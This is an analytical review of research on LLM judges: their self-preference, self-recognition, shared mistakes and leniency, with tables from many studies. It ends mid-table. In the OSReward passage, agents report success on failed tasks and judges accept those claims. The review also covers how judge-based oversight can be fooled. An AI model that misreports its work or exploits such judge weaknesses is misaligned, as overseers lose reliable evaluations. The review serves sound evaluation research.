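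Roytburg and colleagues write that only two judges change sign between the rules, but their figures show four. Most of these values are close to zero, so the changes matter little for any one judge. For most judges, the averages in the "all matches" column are lower than the main results imply, so the table is a better guide to the effect of matching than to the size of the bias.

Poor matches can also work in the other direction. On two news-summary datasets, GPT-4's excess was −18 and −23 points, meaning that it chose other models' losing summaries much more often than its own. The other models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, are all newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries.

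### Most of the measured bias disappears, but less in large judges

Roytburg and colleagues' best-known figure is 89.6%, but their abstract and introduction describe it differently. According to the abstract, about half of the earlier results remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the bias survives. According to the introduction, uncertainty in judging accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, which means that most of the bias disappears.

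The introduction's figure for the reduction in bias is correct. The conclusion gives the remaining bias as 10.4%, and the two figures add up to 100%. The individual results also confirm it, with an average reduction of 89.55% over all judges and tests except the news summaries. For example, a fall from 41.4 to −2.3 points is a reduction of 105.6%, and a fall from 22.3 to 11.9 points is a reduction of 46.6%.

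Judges with a negative excess have reductions above 100%, which raise the average. Counting each of these as exactly 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The average also hides a difference between small and large judges. Between 31% and 40% of the uncorrected rate remains for Qwen2.5 72B on the three tests with known answers, and more than half remains for Qwen2.5 32B on AlpacaEval.

The corrected excess in points for the judges on those three tests shows how far the trend extends beyond Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval.

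| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
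| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

On MMLU, the excess rises with size in all three families. On programming, the largest judge in each family has a higher excess than the smallest, although Qwen2.5 32B does not fit this pattern. On maths, only Qwen2.5 shows a large increase, and its highest value is based on 20 cases. The Llama judges have no excess on maths at any size.

Factors other than size also affect self-preference. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but their excesses on MMLU differ by 16 points. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B has an excess of 22.9 points, nearly twice that of Qwen2.5 32B, although the two had different reference models.

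### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to keep a judge's ability from hiding its bias is to use answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders:

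bias = ρ(own) − ρ(others)

Here ρ(own) is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer in both orders. For pairs of answers from other models, one of which serves as the target, ρ(others) is the share in which the judge chooses the target in both orders.

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. The highest self-preference value was 0.307 (95% interval 0.259 to 0.350), for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. The lowest was −0.229 (95% interval −0.270 to −0.183), for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both values are much further from zero than chance would explain.

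Size has little to do with the differences in bias between judges. Among the 16 judges whose parameter counts Yang and colleagues list, the rank correlation between total size and bias is about 0.2, which could be chance. Three DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters each, but their bias values are 0.226 (V3.2), 0.024 (V3-0324) and −0.097 (R1-0528). The two Gemma 3 judges favour themselves, with values of 0.181 at 12 billion parameters and 0.152 at 27 billion, a difference too small to mean much.

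Whether Llama judges become more biased against their own answers with size depends on the measure. Their self-preference score falls from −0.001 at 3 billion parameters to −0.060 at 8 billion and −0.151 at 70 billion. But the 3B score is near zero because that judge almost never chooses the same answer in both orders. It chose its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, and the target answer by another model in 0.7%, so its score could not have been much below zero. The ratio of these two rates avoids this limit. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answer a quarter as often as a target answer by another model, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 44% as often, so by this measure the 70B judge is less biased against itself than the 8B judge.

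Yang and colleagues subtract ρ(others) to remove a judge's general preference for certain styles or lengths, but this corrects only for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Their definition includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge consistently prefers one answer, exactly one of the two cases counts towards ρ(others), whatever the reason for the preference. ρ(others) is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers detailed answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself, even if it would like the same answers just as much from another model.

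The equal-quality labels are also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer scores that differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the threshold for equality. Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and the labels agreed with these groups for 79.8% of pairs. The experts worked on cases chosen to be difficult, so the labels may be more accurate on ordinary ones.

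Even the direction of the bias depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 8B preferred other models' answers in this study, but in the study by Roytburg and colleagues it had a corrected excess of 6.8 points in its own favour on AlpacaEval. One method uses pairs of about equal quality and the other uses answers that have lost to a reference, and a judge may treat these comparisons differently.

### Grading against a list of criteria

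Self-preference can also affect a judge that sees only one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges that had to say whether an answer met a single criterion. In IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the criteria are instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that the code must pass. The researchers look only at criteria that an answer fails and calculate

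ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 1.5 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures 50% more often.

The effect of size differs between the two tests. Qwen 3's ratio on LiveCodeBench falls from 2.21 at 4 billion parameters to 1.08 at 30 billion and 0.83 at 235 billion. On IFEval, the ratios at the same sizes are 1.06, 1.05 and 1.30, but the intervals for the smallest and largest judges overlap. Gemma 3's ratio on LiveCodeBench is 1.54 at 4 billion parameters and about 1 at 12 and 27 billion.

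GPT-5 has the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, at 20.15 (95% interval 16.57 to 24.58), followed by GPT-oss 120B at 5.97. GPT-5 is also the most accurate judge on this test, with 97% of its verdicts correct. For example, a judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20 and a difference of 19 points. A judge that passes 50% and 75% would have a ratio of only 1.5 but a larger difference of 25 points. Ratios therefore make accurate judges look more biased, while differences in points can make them look less biased.

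GPT-5's failures are probably also harder to spot. A model that programs well fails mainly the hardest tests, and if it missed a problem when writing the code, it may miss it again when judging the code. The method of Roytburg and colleagues would correct for this by comparing the judge's own code with other code that fails the same test. The ratio doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 20.15 would remain after the correction.

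HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by people, has no program to check the verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and overrated its own total score by about 4 points. In the worst case, a model's score shifted by 10 points, enough to change a ranking of leading models. The two Llama 4 judges were stricter with themselves, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, and size again made little difference. Qwen 3's ratio rose slightly with size, from 0.96 to 1.06 and then 1.12, while Gemma 3's fell from 1.16 to 1.03 and then rose to 1.10.

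Self-preference also depends on how the judge gives its verdict. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored each answer or checked individual criteria. A developer who has to use a model to grade its own answers can therefore reduce the bias by avoiding direct comparisons.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before the verdict lowers harmful self-preference, but whether it weakens a judge's preference for its own text is less clear. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, both answering directly and reasoning step by step, and then tested versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues calculated the corrected excess for the same five judges with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives averages over the five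 judges.

| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, direct | 50% | 66% | 52% |
| Harmful rate, step by step | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Harmful rate, reasoning models | 22% | 49% | 11% |
| Corrected excess, direct (points) | 2.1 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| Corrected excess, step by step (points) | 8.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

With the reasoning models, the harmful rate falls most on maths and programming, where a judge can check its work. On maths, the rate among the Qwen reasoning models still rises with size, from 17% at 7 billion parameters to 24% at 14 billion and 35% at 32 billion. On programming, it falls from 16% to 13% and then 5%. The reasoning models judge their own new answers rather than the original models' answers, so part of the change may come from having different mistakes to judge.

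With reasoning, the corrected excess falls on MMLU and programming but rises on maths. Roytburg and colleagues find little evidence that reasoning helps, and write that self-preference on MMLU rises overall. The uncorrected rate does rise for four of the five judges, but the corrected excess on MMLU falls for all five. The comparison is still weak, because the two conditions cover very different numbers of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 145 MMLU cases without reasoning and 887 with it.

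Two other results suggest that reasoning alone doesn't remove the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, the excess over the panel was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 32B, and 4.8 and 0.6 points for two reasoning models built on it. These differences are well within the panel's margin of error. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. Reasoning may therefore lower the harmful rate mainly by helping the judge find mistakes, equally in its own answers and in those of other models.

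## Self-recognition, familiar text and similarity between models

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises its own writing, because it favours any text it finds predictable, or because it shares the beliefs behind an answer, including mistaken ones. These explanations lead to different predictions about larger judges. If recognition is the cause, self-preference should grow as models get better at telling their own text from other models'. If the cause is predictable text or shared beliefs, a judge should also favour closely related models, and as models from different companies become more alike, it should favour all of them. The best-known evidence is for recognition, but most of it fits other explanations equally well.

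### Picking out one's own summary

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model summarised every article, and each article also had a human-written summary. The researchers showed a model its own summary next to another one and asked which it had written. In a separate prompt, they asked which it preferred. The score for each question is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation, so guessing gives 0.5.

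| Model | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 |

GPT-4 scores clearly higher on both measures, but position bias explains part of the ordering. Swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. A model that chooses mostly by position will score close to 0.5 on both questions, regardless of what it can recognise.

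Differences in quality don't seem to fully explain GPT-4's preference for its own summaries. Human raters chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, smaller leads than GPT-4 gave itself. However, a consistent judge can choose one model's summaries in a large majority of comparisons even if they are only slightly better.

Recognition was much weaker when the models were given one summary at a time. On average, GPT-4 put the probability that it had written a summary at 4% for its own summaries, 1% for human ones and 20% for Llama 2's.

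### Training a model to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. They also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| Training | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
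|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| More vowels, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The model was trained only to recognize its own summaries, not to judge quality, but its preference for them rose with recognition, even on the collection it hadn't trained on. Judges slightly preferred the summaries it wrote before the training, so the training had not simply made its summaries better.

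Panickssery and colleagues included the unrelated tasks to check that training itself didn't distort the results, and they point out that these models fall on the same line as the others. But the last two rows also suggest a simpler explanation. Learning to pick the longer summary teaches a model nothing about authorship, yet it moved both scores on CNN to below 0.2. The recognition and preference prompts are almost identical apart from the question, and both require the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question is. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary may also do so when asked which one it prefers. The two scores would then rise together even if recognition had no influence on an untrained judge.

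The results for Llama 2 are less convincing. The text reports more than 90% accuracy for both models after training, but Llama 2's recognition scores range from 0.454 to 0.793. One version of Llama 2 was trained to answer "1" every time, so it should score 0.5 on everything, but its recognition score on CNN is 0.949.

The experiment therefore shows that recognition training can make a model favour its own text, but not that ordinary judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that proving the causal link would require better tools for studying what happens inside a model.

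They also told the judge who had written each summary. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped labels. On CNN, swapping the labels only lowered it from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2 showed no effect on either collection. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that such labels shift verdicts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference. Labels can influence a judge, but these results don't establish whether a judge works out the author when there is no label.

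### Recognition in newer and larger models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no self-recognition in ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. When the models picked a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these families wrote only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

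This test requires a model to identify itself by name as well as recognise its own style. A model may have little information about itself, because most of its training data predates its release. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 didn't exist yet. A judge that can't identify itself by name could still favour its own style.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models whether they had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones, below the 90% a model would get by always saying no. The gap mostly reflects how often the models said yes, but their yes answers were usually wrong.

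In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models recognized their own text, using summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they gave a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Models did better when comparing two texts than when seeing only one, and stronger models generally did better.

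Much of that advantage seems to come from models claiming whichever text they think is better. Recognition was almost perfect against much weaker models but worse than chance against stronger ones. Models gave very similar answers when St. Amand and colleagues asked them which of two texts was better instead of which was their own. Differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues had earlier found that models chose the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it.

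Suppose a model always prefers the better of two texts and says it wrote that one. If its own text is better in 80% of pairs, it will score 80% on both recognition and self-preference. A weaker model whose text is better in 20% of pairs will score 20% on both. Across such models, recognition and self-preference scores would rise together with ability, even though none of the models could tell which text it had written.

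This rule doesn't explain every result. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although human raters liked Llama 2's least. St. Amand and colleagues also estimated how well models would recognise their own text against that of a rival model with the same rating from human voters. In pairwise comparisons, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model set-ups, and for 17 of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Some models may therefore really be able to recognise their own text. But a model that prefers its own style would also do well on this test if it claimed whichever text it preferred, so the preference could be causing the apparent recognition.

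Self-recognition may depend on training as much as on size. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text and the base version did poorly. St. Amand and colleagues note that the tuned model did worse when the texts were of similar length, so it had probably identified some of them by their length.

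St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the training experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-oss 20B and Qwen3 30B. Training these models to identify their own text as theirs could also make them rank their own answers higher on AlpacaEval. This is better evidence than the original experiment gave, because ranking many answers is quite different from answering "1" or "2". But it still comes from judges that researchers had trained to look for their own text.

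### Predictable text

Perplexity measures how well a model can predict a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the prompt and all earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of one tenth, it is 10. A model usually has low perplexity on its own text because it writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely.

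Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour their own answers because they find them more predictable. They used Chatbot Arena conversations and six open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in the judge's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about equally often whether they or another model had written it. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did.

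A judge that favours text it finds predictable will also favour text by other models that resembles its own. If its perplexity is 3.0 on its own answer, 3.2 on an answer by a model from the same family and 5.0 on one by an unrelated model, it will favour the second answer almost as much as its own. Consistent with this, Pombal and colleagues found that judges also overrated answers by other models in their family, even when a program could check every criterion. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

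The effect of size is harder to predict. Text from any source is usually more predictable to a larger model, so the effect depends on whether the gap in predictability between the model's own text and other text widens or narrows as size increases. Wataoka and colleagues did not compare enough sizes to answer this, and they couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges they tested. It agreed with human raters in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Their measure of bias is the difference between these two rates, 0.52.

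Errors in human votes could account for much of this figure. Suppose a judge's answers are truly better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. The judge's answers then win 82 votes, 81 of them correct, and the other answers win 18, 9 of them correct. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers but 50% of the votes against them, a bias of 0.49. GPT-4's answers won about 88% of the votes in these data, so its score of 0.52 is weak evidence that it unfairly favored its own text.

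*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides some evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. Its judges evaluated models' selections, so there was no writing style to recognise. Each model's pattern of selections was distinctive and should have been most familiar to that model, but self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. Familiarity could still matter for written answers, because a familiar pattern of choices isn't the same as predictable wording.

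### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Their similarity measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

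For example, suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and always give one answer with full confidence. Independent models would both be right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so c_exp is 0.41. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same option. If the models actually agree on 70% of questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / 0.59, or about 0.49.

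Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured similarity between models on the multiple-choice questions. The models then answered the same questions without options, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

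Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The table gives the remaining correlation between similarity and score.

| Family | Smallest judge | Larger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.60 | 32B: 0.43; 72B: 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.65 | 70B: 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.65 | 27B: 0.65 |

The correlation is weaker in the larger Qwen and Llama judges but not in the larger Gemma judge. With only 39 models, each of these drops could be due to chance.

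The effect probably weakens as judges become more accurate, because they make fewer mistakes for other models to share. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 questions, passes answers that match its own and fails the rest. Two models are each right on 60 of those 70. One model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15 of the other 30 questions, and the second does so on 5. The judge passes 75 answers from the first model and 65 from the second, although both are equally accurate. If the judge were wrong on only 10 questions and the models shared the same fractions of its mistakes, the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 3.

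However, stronger models may share more of their remaining mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and harder questions explained little of the rise. These models are from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not continue in current ones. The panel studies described earlier found strongly correlated errors among newer judges but didn't test whether the correlation grows with ability.

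Shared mistakes would lead a judge to overrate its own answers and those of similar models. They can't fully explain the largest judges' preference for their own answers, because some still showed it when Roytburg and colleagues compared the judges' answers only with others containing the same error. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations. To prove that similarity causes higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

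### Rewording the answers

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, disguising them should reduce its self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason. Five judges, from Qwen2.5 7B to DeepSeek-V3, then compared their own answers with the other models' answers. The analysis covers only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

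The larger judges were more accurate overall but had more trouble rejecting their own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3's judgments put its win rate against the other models at 73%, when the true rate was 66%. When the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since a judge that treats an answer as correct may both prefer it and identify it as its own.

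Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The same edits had much less effect on judges comparing other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality. The table gives results for four other judges. Accuracy covers only cases where the judge's own answer is wrong, while recognition covers all cases.

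| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Recognition, original | Recognition, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng take the results as support for recognition, but familiarity explains them at least as well. Replacing words that a model chose itself makes the text less predictable to that model in particular. This would explain why other judges hardly reacted, and why Mistral Small improved most although it rarely recognised its own answers even before the words were replaced.

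A test with code supports the same conclusion. When another model rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's faulty programs in a different style, without changing what they did, the judge more often chose the rival model's correct program. Against GPT-3.5, the judge's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while recognition stayed at about 14%. Lower recognition therefore can't explain the improvement, although the test seems to have included only about 22 such cases.

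Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Both recognition and harmful self-preference increased, whereas self-preference should have fallen further if style were the main cause. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. This supports the shared-mistakes account, although the judge may also have weakened arguments it disagreed with when paraphrasing them.

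They also separated style from opinion by having each judge write a reason for its rival's option, and the rival write one for the judge's option. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it, but the two smaller judges became less accurate. Larger judges may be more sensitive to their own style, but they probably also write better arguments.

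Together, the rewording experiments support familiarity and shared beliefs more than recognition. But disguising a judge's own answers doesn't always make its verdicts more accurate. Across all pairs with one correct answer, the synonym swaps raised accuracy for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

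## Leniency: passing answers that people would fail

A lenient judge errs mostly in the answer's favour. In pass/fail grading, it passes wrong answers (false passes) more readily than it fails right ones (false fails). In numerical scoring, it gives higher marks on average than people do. Larger judges usually pass fewer wrong answers than smaller ones, mainly because they make fewer errors of any kind. It is less clear whether they are also stricter when unsure, although some large judges mark more harshly than people.

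Leniency doesn't show when a judge only chooses between two answers. If people would score the answers 4 and 6 out of 10 and the judge would score them 7 and 9, both would pick the same winner. When both answers are wrong, the judge's choice doesn't show whether it would have passed either of them. Correlation can also hide an offset. Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlate with human scores at 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

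### Fewer errors or a lower standard

In their trivia study, Thakur and colleagues separate how often a judge errs from which way it errs. They assume that it gives the correct verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise its verdict has nothing to do with the answer, and it says "correct" with probability P_+. It therefore passes a wrong answer with probability

(1 − P_c) · P_+

and fails a right one with probability (1 − P_c) · (1 − P_+). Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The two error rates, 5% and 20%, add up to 1 − P_c, so P_c is 0.75. P_+ is the false passes' share of that sum, 20/25 or 0.80.

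The last column of the table follows from the published values of P_c and P_+.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% |

The larger Llama 3.1 judge passes about half as many wrong answers as the smaller one because it errs less often. The two have the same P_+, so the larger judge is no stricter when it does err.

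Thakur and colleagues nevertheless write that the tendency to pass answers when in doubt is stronger in small models. Their published values don't show this. P_+ is 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, and it is 0.74 for Llama 3 8B and 0.90 for Llama 3 70B.

However, the values for the two small judges can't be right. If a share s of answers is right, the model predicts that a judge will pass a share

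P_c · s + (1 − P_c) · P_+

of all answers. People passed 69.75% of the answers in this study. Both small judges have a published P_c of 0.63, so even with a P_+ of 1 they would pass only 81%. In fact, Llama 2 7B passed 85% and Llama 3 8B passed 83%.

We can also estimate the error rates from each judge's pass rate and Scott's pi. These estimates are rough because the published pi is an average over nine models.

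| Family | Wrong answers passed | P_+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 56%, 25%, 35% | 0.96, 0.86, 0.96 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 46%, 13% | 0.98, 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 20%, 11% | 0.80, 0.81 |

For Llama 3.1, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, these estimates are within about 2 points of those from the published values. For Mistral 7B, the share of wrong answers passed rises from 26% to 38%, and P_+ rises from 0.87 to 0.95. This gives some support to the claim about small models, since three of the four judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters now have a P_+ of at least 0.95. But Llama 3 is the only family in which P_+ clearly falls with size. The judges' overall error rate changes more with size, and more regularly, than P_+ does.

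JudgeLM 7B's published P_+ of 0.19 would make it an exception, but that figure may be the probability of saying "incorrect". The judge passed 75% of all answers. A P_+ of 0.19 would give about 53%, while a P_+ of 0.81 would give 73%.

### Incomplete answers and one-word replies

Even the best judges in the trivia study passed most incomplete answers. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers from Llama 2 7B by type of error and counted how many of each type GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B failed. GPT-4 Turbo failed 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama 3 70B failed 97%. But they failed only 34% and 23% of the answers that gave part of the required information, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers.

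Some of this leniency may reflect a different standard rather than a missed error. Under the guidelines for human raters, "December" should fail when the answer is "December 20", but the shorter judge prompts contained no such rule. A person without the guidelines might pass the list of monarchs too.

Incomplete work is also the main problem for newer judges of computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer to carry out tasks. In *OSReward* (2026), unfinished tasks account for two thirds of all the judges' errors, and for at least 48% of each judge's. The judges rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often pass a failed run that ends with a claim of success. The strongest judges are more balanced but still lenient, with about two false passes for every false fail, compared with three to one across all judges.

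Thakur and colleagues also tested judges on fixed replies that did not answer the question. Judges mostly failed a reply that repeated the question, but they passed "Yes" and "Sure" more often. Llama 2 70B passed many of these replies, consistent with its tendency to pass nearly everything it is unsure about. Thakur and colleagues suggest that an unrelated reply may confuse a judge about what to grade, so that it grades one of the reference answers instead. Some judges made the opposite mistake and failed answers copied word for word from the reference list.

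A larger judge doesn't always give fewer false passes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Qwen2.5's false-pass rate is lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rises sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, and is elevated again in larger models.

### False passes in newer judges

When most answers are right, a judge can pass nearly everything and still seem accurate. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and only about 7.5% of those items were invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid items but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

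A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on 91% of items, slightly less than the 92.5% it would reach by passing everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid items, the lowest share of any judge. Its overall agreement would be about 82%, so a developer who chose a judge by raw agreement would reject the one that caught the most invalid feedback.

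In the trivia study's terms, the typical judge here recognises whether an item is valid about 21% of the time (P_c) and, when it doesn't, passes the item 95% of the time (P_+). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are 37% and 74%. Jain and colleagues found that giving a minority of a panel a veto could close part of this gap. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of invalid items, while rejecting any item that at least four judges failed caught 31%. But about a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

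Newer judges that are given a reference answer make far fewer errors, but they differ widely in whether they err toward leniency or strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten judges grade 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions. Each judge graded every answer with three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, giving about 3,600 verdicts per judge. Average accuracy was 96.5%. The table shows the errors of seven judges.

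| Judge | False passes | False fails | False passes as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 55 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
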